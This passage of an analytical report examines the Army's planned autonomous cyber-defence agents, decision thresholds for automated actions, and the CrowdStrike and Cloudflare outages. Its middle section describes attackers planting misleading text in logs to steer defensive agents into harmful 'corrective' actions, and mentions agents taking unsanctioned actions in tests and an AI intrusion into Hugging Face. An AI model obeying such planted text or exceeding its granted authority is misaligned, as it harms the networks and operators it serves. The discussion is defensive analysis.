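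Each agent learns one job, such as data engineer or host analyst, and must qualify for it before going on missions, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. The agents work first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then on the Army's real network. In October, ARCYBER's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said Lexington had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents. A governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

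Eubank says all work has a human in the loop for now. But according to MeriTalk's report of the same speech, he also says that the agents' teams check in with the human team daily and that people check their work, which sounds more like a review afterwards than approval of each action. Such a review would not be enough for an agent that isolates servers, though it is enough for one that only searches logs, since a wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it.

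Even the review afterwards may not be thorough. Eubank told the conference that an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Nobody can properly check six months of work in a day, so the reviewers must be sampling it or relying on summaries.

Griffin would change what the software does as well as how fast it works. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), written for the Army, describes ARCYBER's NimbusAI as finding a threat in the data and leaving the soldier to choose the response. Pugh says Griffin's first awards are for the "take action" element, in which the system responds either within parameters set by a human operator or together with one. In August, he described full autonomy as something for "perhaps in the future" and said it raised policy and legal questions. Eubank has asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act at all.

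ARCYBER is much less cautious about using agents for attack. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another of its programmes, ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not known whether a working version exists.

ARCYBER plans to loosen the guardrails on its agents step by step as they prove reliable. This is sensible, but establishing reliability takes longer than it may seem. Eubank says that no agent has strayed so far, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, but does not say how many actions the agents have taken. If an agent completes n independent actions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 actions without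 a serious error, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

The record also has to cover the task in question. Months of reading logs without mistakes don't show when an agent would isolate a server. A better test would be to have the agent propose such actions while analysts decide without seeing its proposals, and then compare its proposals with their decisions. The record should start again when the model changes.

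### When an action is worth the risk of a mistake

Elementary decision theory gives administrators who can set confidence thresholds a starting point for choosing them. Let p be the probability that an event is an attack, L the loss that a correct action avoids if it is an attack, and C the harm done by acting if it is harmless.

The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C, because acting does damage only when there was no attack. The expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Acting is better when

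(1 − p)C < pL

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L. If acting by mistake would do as much harm as an attack, the defence should act when an attack is more likely than not. L should be the loss the action prevents, minus any disruption it causes when the attack is real.

Isolating an office laptop by mistake wastes a little of its user's time, say a harm of C = 1. Leaving an attacker on it does much more harm, say L = 50, because the attacker can use it to reach other machines. The defence should therefore isolate the laptop when the probability that an attacker is on it exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, even if it will be wrong most of the time.

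Mistakenly shutting down a server that schedules deliveries of fuel and ammunition would stop those deliveries, so C = 200. The loss from the attack would again be 50, so the threshold is 200/250, or 80%. At the base rate assumed earlier, where 9% of alarms were real, an alarm would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

The formula compares only acting and doing nothing, but the Army can also have IRON ask an analyst. Suppose IRON is 85% confident of an attack on the server, which is above the threshold. Acting has an expected loss of 0.15 × 200 = 30, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.85 × 50 = 42.5. If an analyst's time counts as a loss of 1 and a real attack does 10 worth of damage while IRON waits for the answer, asking has an expected loss of 0.85 × 10 + 1 = 9.5. That is far lower than either alternative, provided that the analyst judges correctly under time pressure,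 which Patriot crews in 2003 did not always do.

For the server, waiting remains the better choice until the damage done during the wait reaches about 34, out of the 50 that the attack would do in total. For the laptop, asking makes no sense, since the analyst's time is worth as much as the damage from the mistake that asking might prevent. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for frequent alarms about unimportant machines. For other alarms, it depends on how quickly an attack does its damage and how soon somebody answers.

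### Actions that can and cannot be undone

Much of C depends on whether people can reverse the action. The table sorts some common defensive actions. The first two and patching appear in accounts of the Army's solicitation, and the others are standard practice elsewhere.

| Action | Can people undo it? | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address temporarily | Yes, and the block expires by itself | Messages and orders that failed in the meantime |
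| Isolate a machine | Yes, by reconnecting it | Whatever the machine should have done while offline |
| Disable a user's account | Yes | The user's access during the interruption |
| Move a suspicious file to quarantine | Yes, if the tool keeps the file | Work that needed the file |
| End a running program | No, though the program can start again | Unsaved work and evidence held in memory |
| Install a patch | Sometimes, if the old version still works with the data | Service during the change and the repair |
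| Delete files or wipe a machine | No, except from a backup | Everything since the last backup |

Even for the actions marked "yes", the lasting loss depends on when they are taken and how long they last. Isolating the logistics server for two minutes at night is probably harmless, but doing so for two hours while trucks are loading may leave a unit without fuel. An action's tier should therefore depend on the machine and the timing as well as the type of command.

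An expiry time makes an action safer than an undo button does, because a mistaken action ends even if nobody notices it. It also works when the undo command cannot get through. Security tools usually leave an isolated machine connected to their management server so that someone can release it, but a firewall rule that mistakenly blocks that server cuts off this route too. If the attack is real, however, the attacker may come back when the block expires.

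Any action an agent takes against an attacker shows him that he has been detected, and this cannot be undone. He may then switch to another way in that the defenders have not found, or destroy data before he loses access. Human responders sometimes watch an intruder for days to find all his footholds before they remove him. An agent that isolates the first compromised machine within seconds prevents this.

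### Where the threshold rule breaks down

The rule works only if p is well calibrated: among all the events to which the system gives a probability of 85%, about 85% should turn out to be attacks. Suppose the true share is 60%. Following the rule, IRON would still isolate the logistics server, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 200 = 80, when doing nothing would have had an expected loss of only 0.6 × 50 = 30.

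Language models can produce a percentage on request, but that doesn't make the percentage calibrated. Checking calibration requires many cases whose true explanation is known. The Army will collect plenty of these for laptops, but it will see far fewer credible attacks on logistics servers, so it will have the least evidence where mistakes do the most harm. IRON's actions also make the evidence worse, because once it has isolated a machine, people may not investigate whether the attack was real.

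A threshold calibrated for one version of a model may not suit a later one. If administrators set a threshold of 80% and the next version scores the same events higher, IRON's authority widens without anyone deciding to widen it. Published accounts of Griffin say who may change the thresholds, but not who may change the model or whether AWS and WWT can do so without the Army retesting it.

The rule also applies to each decision separately, although copies of one model can make the same mistake at many sites. Suppose IRON detects the same unusual behaviour in the logistics software at 100 bases and gives a 90% probability of attack. Since this exceeds the 80% threshold, it isolates all 100 servers. Even if the probability is well calibrated, there is a 10% chance that every shutdown is wrong and that deliveries stop at all 100 bases.

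If no server were working, the bases could not help one another. Suppose wrongly shutting down all 100 servers is five times as bad per server as losing one. C then rises from 200 to 1,000, and the threshold rises from 80% to about 95%, so IRON should hold back.

However, a real attack on 100 servers is also worse than 100 separate attacks. If L, the loss that the shutdown avoids, rises fivefold as well, the threshold stays at 80%. But if the attacker wants to stop deliveries, shutting down every server largely achieves his aim, so L may hardly rise at all. I expect C to rise faster than L in most such cases, but that depends on what the servers do.

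A simple precaution would be to cap how many similar high-tier actions IRON may take in an hour without a person's confirmation. The cap would slow the response to a real mass attack, but mostly after the first few servers, when the pattern is already clear enough to justify a person's attention. The accounts of the solicitation mention no such cap.

### What "roughly 90 percent" leaves out

The Army has one measure of how well its software detects attacks, a success rate for Panoptic Junction, ARCYBER's AI monitoring platform. Pugh said in October that the platform detects malicious activity at a success rate of roughly 90 percent. In August 2025, FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) gave 87 percent for the prototype.

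If the number means that the platform catches nine attacks in ten, the most important missing figure is how often it flags harmless events. Suppose two detectors both catch 90% of attacks, and one event in 10,000 is malicious, the base rate used earlier. If the first wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000, about 47% of its alarms are correct. If the second wrongly flags one in 100, fewer than 1% are. The first is good enough for isolating laptops but not the logistics server, and the second is not good enough for either.

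It is also unclear what the Army counted as a success. An attack consists of many events, and a platform may get credit for detecting just one of them after the attacker has taken the data. The result also depends on whether the testers used well-known attacks or new ones, and whether they tried to avoid detection. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether the rise from 87% to 90% reflects a better platform or an easier test.

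Pugh's premise for Griffin is that an adversary launches thousands of autonomous attacks at once. If there were 5,000 and the 90% detection rate held, 500 would go undetected, and a faster response would not stop them.

Griffin adds another source of error because even after IRON correctly detects an attack, it must choose the right action and the right machine. The Army would learn more from counting how often IRON's proposed actions were right, for each type of action and level of machine importance, than from any single success rate.

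### How reliable AI defenders have been in tests

Independent tests of AI agents that carry out defensive actions are hard to find. Tests of how well agents investigate attacks are more common. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight multi-step attacks in a controlled Microsoft cloud environment and collected the logs in 57 tables. They gave language-model agents 589 questions of the kind an analyst has to answer, such as which account an attacker used next. The agents had to query the logs for answers and could earn partial credit for intermediate findings.

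The average score across models was 0.249 out of 1, and the best model reached 0.368. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones very probably do better, so the scores are a poor guide to what IRON could achieve. The questions all concern real attacks, so even a perfect score would not show how often an agent mistakes harmless activity for an attack. An Army test would also need long stretches of ordinary traffic.

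A defensive agent can make honest mistakes, but attackers can also mislead it because they can write some of what it reads. Logs record names, addresses and requests that come from outside, and a language model may treat text in them as an instruction or a trustworthy explanation. Attackers could also fool older detection software, but not with written instructions or explanations.

Pasquini and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied this danger in agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They planted misleading text in the data that the agents monitored, and showed that it could lead the agents to take "corrective" actions that made the systems less secure. They also proposed a filter to clean the data before agents read it. The agents did IT maintenance, so the experiment doesn't give a failure rate for military defences. But IRON would share their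 essential features, since it would read data that outsiders can influence and have the authority to act on it.

An attacker can also defeat the threshold by manipulating IRON's confidence. Raising its confidence that a harmless event is an attack from 50% to 90% can make it shut down the server, and lowering its confidence during a real attack lets the attacker work undisturbed. A higher threshold helps prevent false shutdowns but makes real attacks easier to hide. It is safer to require evidence from a source the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a second sensor on another machine, before IRON does anything hard to undo.

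An agent may also do things nobody has authorised, even without an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in August 2026, or about 8%. It did not test defensive agents, so 8% is not an estimate of how often IRON's runs would go wrong. Sok called an OpenAI model's intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face a "reality check".

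Confidence thresholds govern only when IRON uses the powers it has been given, so they can't stop it from exceeding them. The enforcement tools have to impose that limit. If Microsoft Defender accepts only certain commands from IRON, for certain machines and at a certain rate, a misled or disobedient agent can do no more than those limits allow.

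## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Limits on what a defence may do give no protection if the defence itself crashes. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small file of new detection rules to its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers running Falcon crashed. The file triggered a programming error that had been in the software since February. No attacker was involved, and Falcon had not mistaken anything for an attack.

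### A sensor inside the kernel

On Windows, part of Falcon's sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and every running program. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user mode. If a word processor tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running, but the same error in a kernel driver makes Windows stop the whole machine, because the system's own data may be corrupted.

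Security companies had reasons to accept this risk. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), running in the kernel lets the sensor detect processes starting and files changing across the whole system, and block malicious ones immediately. The driver also loads early during startup to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor by two routes:

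| | Sensor content | Rapid Response Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Program code, AI models and the templates for rules | Rules that describe new attack behaviour |
| How it arrives | With a new version of the sensor | From CrowdStrike's servers, at any time |
| Checks before July 2024 | Full release tests and Microsoft's certification | Mainly an automated check of the file |
| Could customers delay it? | Yes | No |

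CrowdStrike delivers its AI models by the slower route and describes Rapid Response Content as separate from them, so no AI model caused the outage. But a supplier that wants to change its models within minutes will also need a fast route, and will face the same problem.

Microsoft's certification covers each sensor release together with the rule files that exist at the time. Later rule files reach the same kernel driver without certification. As CrowdStrike stresses, these files are configuration data and contain no code. But the driver's code has to read them, and a file it cannot handle can crash the machine just as bad code can.

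### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024, added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's engineers write a rule by entering a pattern in each of a template's fields, and the sensor compares those patterns with activity on the machine. The definition of this template had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

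For five months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the following happened:

1. The sensor prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value.
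2. To apply the new rule, it looked for a 21st address.
3. It read past the end of the list and treated whatever it found there as an address.
4. It checked only that this address was not zero, then tried to read from it. The address pointed to no valid memory, and Windows stopped.

The July file was correct by CrowdStrike's own definition of the template. The mistake was in the sensor, which customers had been running for months. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) simplifies this to say that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which makes it sound as if the file was wrong. The company and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not have exploited the bug.

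### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike's developers tested the template with 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. They then ran a stress test with a rule designed to match any value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field, and they worked.

Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the July file against the template's definition. The file passed because the definition wrongly specified 21 values. More checks against that definition would not have caught the error.

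Loading the file on one ordinary Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault, since Windows programs use named pipes all the time. But CrowdStrike tested only the first rule written with each template this way, and relied on the validator for later ones. It also sent the file to all customers at once.

The repairs were simple. On the day of the faulty update, CrowdStrike wrote code to check the number of fields, and by 25 July it had changed the sensor's code so it could not read past the end of the list. It now tests every new rule before release, and tests each field of a template with something other than a wildcard. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

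### From release to recovery

According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The release came on Friday afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. The first reports came from Australia, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed as cybersecurity firm welcomes court*, and the problems spread as offices opened elsewhere. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were not affected.

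The withdrawal came too late for machines that had already loaded the file. The file was still on their disks and the driver loaded early in startup, so each restart led to the same crash, usually before the sensor could download the correction. A few machines downloaded it in time, some after as many as 15 restarts. On most of the others, someone had to start Windows in a limited mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that this had to be done by hand on every computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate it. If the disk was encrypted, the repair usually also required that machine's recovery key, and some organisations kept the keys on servers that had also crashed.

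According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure is close to a full recovery. ITPro reports the first figure as 97% of the affected devices, which overstates the recovery because CrowdStrike was counting all its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If half of them had crashed, the 3% still offline after five days would be about 6% of the crashed machines.

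### What the outage cost

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations that many people depend on. It disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and American emergency phone lines, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Delta Air Lines, which suffered especially badly, says it lost about $500 million. Reuters reports that Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights. ITPro puts the number at 5,000 and reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

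The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the update caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. This figure is usually cited as the total cost, and ITPro presents it as the cost to all affected companies, but it omits smaller firms, foreign firms and most public bodies, as well as the time that stranded passengers lost. Parametrix also modelled the losses rather than adding up audited figures. The worldwide total was probably higher, though nobody seems to have measured it well.

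CrowdStrike's shares lost $25 billion in value over the next 11 days. The drop mainly reflects what investors expected the company to lose in future business and lawsuits, although it is sometimes quoted as a cost of the outage.

### What a staged rollout would have changed

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new sensor versions more carefully than new rules. It says it now releases rules in stages too. A new rule goes first to a small group of test machines, called canaries, and then to larger "rings" of customers. Before each step, the company waits and collects data on crashes, slow performance and sudden jumps in detections, which may be false positives. If something looks wrong, it withdraws the rule.

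To estimate the benefit of a staged release, suppose the July file had been stopped after reaching 1% of the machines. Dividing the $5.4 billion loss by 8.5 million machines gives about $635 per machine, which is a rough and probably low estimate. Suppose also that each repair takes a technician 15 minutes.

| | Sent to all machines | Stopped at the first 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed machines | 8,500,000 | 85,000 |
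| Damage at $635 each | $5.4 billion | $54 million |
| Repair time | about 2.1 million hours | about 21,000 hours |

Limiting the first stage to 1% of machines would have avoided 99% of the damage, and probably a little more, because technicians from unaffected organisations could have helped with repairs. This holds only if the 1% is a representative sample. A sample made up of office laptops would not reveal a fault that appears only on airport check-in terminals.

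Against this stands the cost of leaving the other 99% of machines without the new rule for longer. Let q be the share of updates that are faulty, D the damage if a faulty one reaches everybody, A the hourly losses from attacks that the update would prevent if every machine had it, and T the delay in hours. If a share s of machines goes first and reveals any fault, staging saves q(1 − s)D per update on average and costs (1 − s)AT. It is worthwhile when

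q(1 − s)D > (1 − s)AT

which simplifies to

T < qD / A

The size of the first stage cancels out, although it still affects how reliably the stage reveals faults.

Suppose one update in 10,000 is as bad as the one in July. Then qD is $540,000. If the new rule would prevent one $5 million intrusion every 100 hours across all customers, A is $50,000 an hour and a delay of up to about 11 hours is worth it. If a criminal group is using the method everywhere and the rule would prevent one such intrusion every hour, the limit falls to about six and a half minutes. Only D comes from an estimate, so the exact limits mean little. But the acceptable delay clearly depends on how actively attackers are using the method, so a supplier should not have one fixed schedule for all rules.

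Even six minutes would probably have been enough in July 2024, because the machines crashed almost as soon as they loaded the file. But the rollout would have had to stop automatically. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file while computers were crashing around the world, and it would hardly have reacted faster to a few thousand crashes. A crashed machine cannot send an error report, so the software that controls the rollout has to treat a lack of response from the first ring as a warning.

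Some faults take longer to appear. A new rule may block a payroll program that companies run only at the end of the month, and a supplier could not reasonably delay the update long enough to find out. New weights for an AI model may have faults that cause no crash. To check for these, a supplier could run the old and new versions side by side in the first ring and have people review the cases where the results differ, though this would take longer than counting crashes.

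How fast a supplier needs to send new rules depends more on how soon attackers can use a newly published flaw than on how fast they move through a network. CrowdStrike, in an advertisement for its threat-hunting service, gives 27 seconds as the fastest "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. Nobody can write and test a rule in 27 seconds, so good rules need to be installed beforehand. Attackers take longer to use a new flaw. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that researchers had a working exploit for a serious flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, about a day after its disclosure in autumn 2026. An hour's staging would take about 4% of that day. Nearly two weeks later, about 29 million services were still vulnerable to the flaws disclosed in PHP that autumn, so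 slow patching by their owners probably matters far more than an hour's delay at the supplier.

### Letting customers choose when

Before the outage, customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor. Many organisations did so, but their computers crashed anyway because the setting did not apply to Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that customers could now also choose where and when these rules arrive, and that it would publish notes on each update. A hospital, for example, could send new rules to its office computers at once and to intensive care a few hours later.

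This gives the hospital some protection from a faulty update, but only if other machines receive the update earlier and somebody notices when they crash. If every customer waited six hours, the fault would hit them all six hours later. The supplier therefore has to keep enough varied machines in the first ring, perhaps by offering a discount to customers who agree to update first.

Most small organisations have nobody to study release notes and will keep the default setting, so the default matters more than the other options. Offering a choice also shifts some of the responsibility from the supplier to the customer. The supplier can point to the customer's setting if an attacker gets in while a rule is delayed, or say that waiting was an option if a rule accepted immediately turns out to be faulty.

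### Moving security software out of the kernel

CrowdStrike's changes cover only its own products. Microsoft, whose operating system these products depend on, has made two broader changes. It now requires members of its Virus Initiative, a programme for security suppliers, to test their incident response and release updates safely. SecurityWeek quotes the main condition, that updates "must be gradual, leverage deployment rings and leverage monitoring". Microsoft sells a rival product, Defender, so it is setting rules for its own competitors. Its head of operating-system security, David Weston, acknowledges the rivalry in CRN's *Microsoft OS security CVP Weston is working with competitors to improve deployment*, but describes Microsoft as a caretaker of the Windows ecosystem.

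In the second, more ambitious change, Microsoft wants security products to run in user mode, where a bug like the one in July would crash the product but leave Windows running. The product could then restart and download a correction. Until it did, the machine would work without protection, so the defence would fail open, whereas Falcon in effect failed closed. Failing open is usually better for a hospital, at least for a few minutes.

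Microsoft then gave selected suppliers a private preview in July 2025, as it had promised in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It released the finished Windows endpoint security platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to its *What's next*. Windows itself now detects important events and reports them to the security product, which can request that Windows block them in supported cases.

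IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that Bitdefender and Sophos plan to support the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to do so in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft expects to have a preview for Defender, and four other suppliers plan to follow by the middle of that year. CrowdStrike regards the platform as an addition to its kernel protections, not a replacement. Microsoft has not banned security drivers from the kernel, so a fault like the one in July 2024 remains possible.

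The suppliers' reluctance has technical grounds. CIO Dive collected the main objections in early 2026, before the platform's release:

- **Timing.** A kernel driver can examine a new process and end it before it does anything. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows architecture, said that software in user mode hears about the process only afterwards, which may be too late.
- **Tampering.** Jeff Tang, an independent security consultant, pointed out that malware in user mode has the same powers as a security product there and could switch it off. Criminals already use programs that disable security software.
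- **Speed.** Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET worried that customers would turn protections off if their computers became slower.

The new platform answers part of the first objection, because Windows can block an event on the product's behalf. How well it does so will depend on which events it covers. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and certain system objects, but not network traffic. Sophos says in *Endpoint security ecosystem* that it has five kernel drivers, two of which intercept network activity, and these two will probably have to stay for now. Answering the other objections will require independent tests of finished products, which do not exist yet.

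Microsoft's plan also creates a new risk of common-mode failure. Today a bug in one supplier's driver crashes only the machines of that supplier's customers, but a bug in a Microsoft component that all the suppliers rely on could disable every product at once. The change may still be worthwhile, since Microsoft can test one component more thoroughly than it can check dozens of other companies' drivers. But Microsoft will need to stage its own updates at least as carefully as it asks other suppliers to stage theirs.

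None of this helps a computer that already cannot start. In 2025 Microsoft introduced quick machine recovery, which lets a computer that keeps crashing connect to the internet from its recovery system and download a fix. If this feature had existed in July 2024 and administrators had switched it on, it could have made much of the manual repair work unnecessary.

### Who pays for a faulty update

American courts have so far held nobody liable for the outage. The three main lawsuits against CrowdStrike raise different questions, and only one deals directly with what a supplier owes its customer.

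Shareholders, led by New York State's comptroller, claimed that CrowdStrike had misled investors about the quality of its testing. They cited former employees who said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026. According to Reuters, he found two statements about federal security requirements questionable but saw too little evidence of an intent to defraud, and he allowed the shareholders to amend their complaint. His ruling was about fraud, so it doesn't mean that the testing was adequate.

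Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike over delays and cancellations. Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides such claims, and the passengers appealed. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* concludes that the ruling effectively shields CrowdStrike from suits by its customers' customers, but this goes too far because the law concerns airlines. A patient whose hospital had to postpone an operation would face other obstacles, such as showing that CrowdStrike owed a duty to somebody it had no contract with.

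Delta's case is the most important for suppliers of installed defences. CrowdStrike's lawyers said in August 2024 that the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million, which is at most 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, partly because courts are often unwilling to let a contract limit liability for that. It also claims computer trespass, saying it had not agreed to receive such updates automatically. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case continue, and it was still under way in January 2026.

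Delta and CrowdStrike each have a reasonable argument. CrowdStrike sent a file to kernel drivers around the world without first trying it on a test machine or a small group of customers, though both precautions were well known and cheap. But other airlines whose computers crashed the same morning recovered sooner, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say that Delta turned down their help. Even if CrowdStrike is liable for the crash, it may not be liable for all five days of cancelled flights. US regulators opened and later closed an investigation of Delta's conduct, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

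A cyber insurer is also refusing to cover United Airlines' losses from the outage. In an Illinois case, the insurer argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports.

If liability limits like the one in Delta's contract hold, customers and their insurers will bear nearly all the cost of a faulty update, although only the supplier can test it before release. The supplier would still risk its reputation, and CrowdStrike's share price suggests that this matters. But customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. By September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) claimed its software was on hundreds of millions of devices and was selling a new product that blocks unauthorised AI agents on them. Lawmakers can also regulate suppliers directly, as the European Union does in its Cyber Resilience Act.

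## Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare had two outages in late 2025, neither involving an attacker. The first, on 18 November, stopped most of its traffic. The file that caused it was generated by a database query, unlike the rule that crashed CrowdStrike's customers' computers, which engineers wrote. The query produced a new version of the file every five minutes, and servers around the world loaded each one automatically. The second outage came on 5 December, after Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool.

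Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It keeps copies of pages in hundreds of cities and filters out attacks before they reach a website's servers. Krebs on Security (2025) cites the company's estimate that roughly 20% of websites use it. When Cloudflare fails, visitors can't reach these sites even if the sites' own servers are working.

### How the bot detector scores a request

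Many visitors to websites are programs, called bots. Some are welcome, such as those that index pages for search engines, but others try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's Bot Management gives each request a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a 1 means the company is quite certain that a program sent the request, and a 99 that a human did. Requests that match known malicious patterns usually get a 1. A machine-learning model produces most of the other scores by estimating the probability that the visitor is human.

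Authority over the response is split between Cloudflare, which supplies the score, and the website's owner, who decides in advance what to do with it. A typical rule might block everything scoring below 30, the range that Cloudflare labels automated or likely automated.

The model bases its estimate on features, which are individual traits of a request, such as a detail of its headers. Cloudflare's servers get the list of features from a "feature file", which the company refreshes every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly.

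### How a permission change doubled the file

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained the outage the same evening in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that generated the file. They wanted to control more precisely what each user's queries could do, so that one bad query could not affect other users.

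As a side effect, users could now see the descriptions of a second, underlying set of tables. The query that built the feature file looked up the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. It had always matched one table, but now it matched two and listed the features again for the second.

The software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60, but the new file exceeded that limit. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the file must have more than doubled or have contained more rows than the model used. Prince does not explain which. The newest version of the software checked the limit but had no instructions for handling a file that exceeded it, so it crashed.

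### Why it looked like an attack

The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every file, good or bad, went to the whole network, so Cloudflare's service kept failing and recovering until all the files were bad.

A software fault does not usually repair itself, but an attacker may well pause and start again, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that had recently been flooding targets with traffic. Their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down, but the timing was a coincidence.

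Cloudflare sensibly updated the database gradually, but this gave no protection because each updated part could send its output everywhere. The gradual update also made the fault harder to diagnose. A staged rollout has to cover everything the change affects, including the files it generates.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers were not confident that the bot file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, sent out an old one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours and ten minutes after the failures began, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's later repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), gives a duration of about two hours and ten minutes, which does not fit Prince's timeline. Prince says that the majority of core traffic stopped, for the first time since 2019, but gives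 no percentage.

### Errors on one proxy, zeros on the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. Both received the bad file. The new proxy returned an error page for any request that depended on the bot detector, so it failed closed. The old one kept handling requests but could not calculate bot scores, so it gave every request a score of zero.

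In Cloudflare's documentation, a bot score of zero means that the detector did not evaluate the request. But a rule that blocks requests scoring below 30 will also block those scoring zero unless its author makes an exception. Prince says customers with rules that blocked bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, while those that did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

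The old proxy failed open for some websites and closed for others, depending on how each owner had written a rule. Few owners had probably considered a broken detector when they wrote theirs. It would be safer to report a missing score as missing and have the owner choose what happens next. Cloudflare has since said that some services will probably offer such a choice.

Other Cloudflare products failed differently on the same day. Its email filter lost one source of information about senders and became less accurate at detecting spam, with no serious effect on customers. Access, which checks employees' identities before letting them into internal applications, blocked most people who were not already logged in. Failing closed inconvenienced them but was right, because if an identity check let everyone through when it broke, attackers could get in by breaking it.

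### When failing open is safer

Let D be the hourly cost of failing closed, r the number of extra attacks that succeed each hour if the defence fails open, and L the loss from each. Failing open is better when

rL < D

Suppose an online shop loses $20,000 in sales for every hour that customers can't reach it. Without its filter, it would suffer one successful attack every 50 hours, and each would cost $200,000. The expected loss from attacks is then $4,000 an hour, so the shop should fail open. But if attackers notice that the filter is down and attack ten times as often, the expected loss rises to $40,000 an hour, and the shop should fail closed.

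Some Cloudflare customers made this choice manually in November by sending visitors straight to their own servers. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites seemed to have bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. He thought criminals already watching a site could see from its public address records that it had lost its protection, and would then launch new attacks. One company he was advising recorded a huge increase in traffic, but did not yet know how much of it was malicious. It is unclear how much harm the bypassing did.

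*The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage* (Hicks, 2025) reports that the monitoring company ThousandEyes measured longer delays at a number of organisations that had rerouted their traffic. Many others could not reroute because they first had to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots, which was also down. Customers that want to be able to fail open need a way to do so that does not depend on the failed supplier.

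For hospitals and water plants the same comparison gives different answers for different connections:

| | Better to fail open | Better to fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Public pages | Administrators' logins and password resets |
| Hospital network | Records and scans that staff use inside the hospital | Suppliers' remote access to equipment |
| Water plant | Readings and alarms passing between controllers and operators | Commands from outside the plant |

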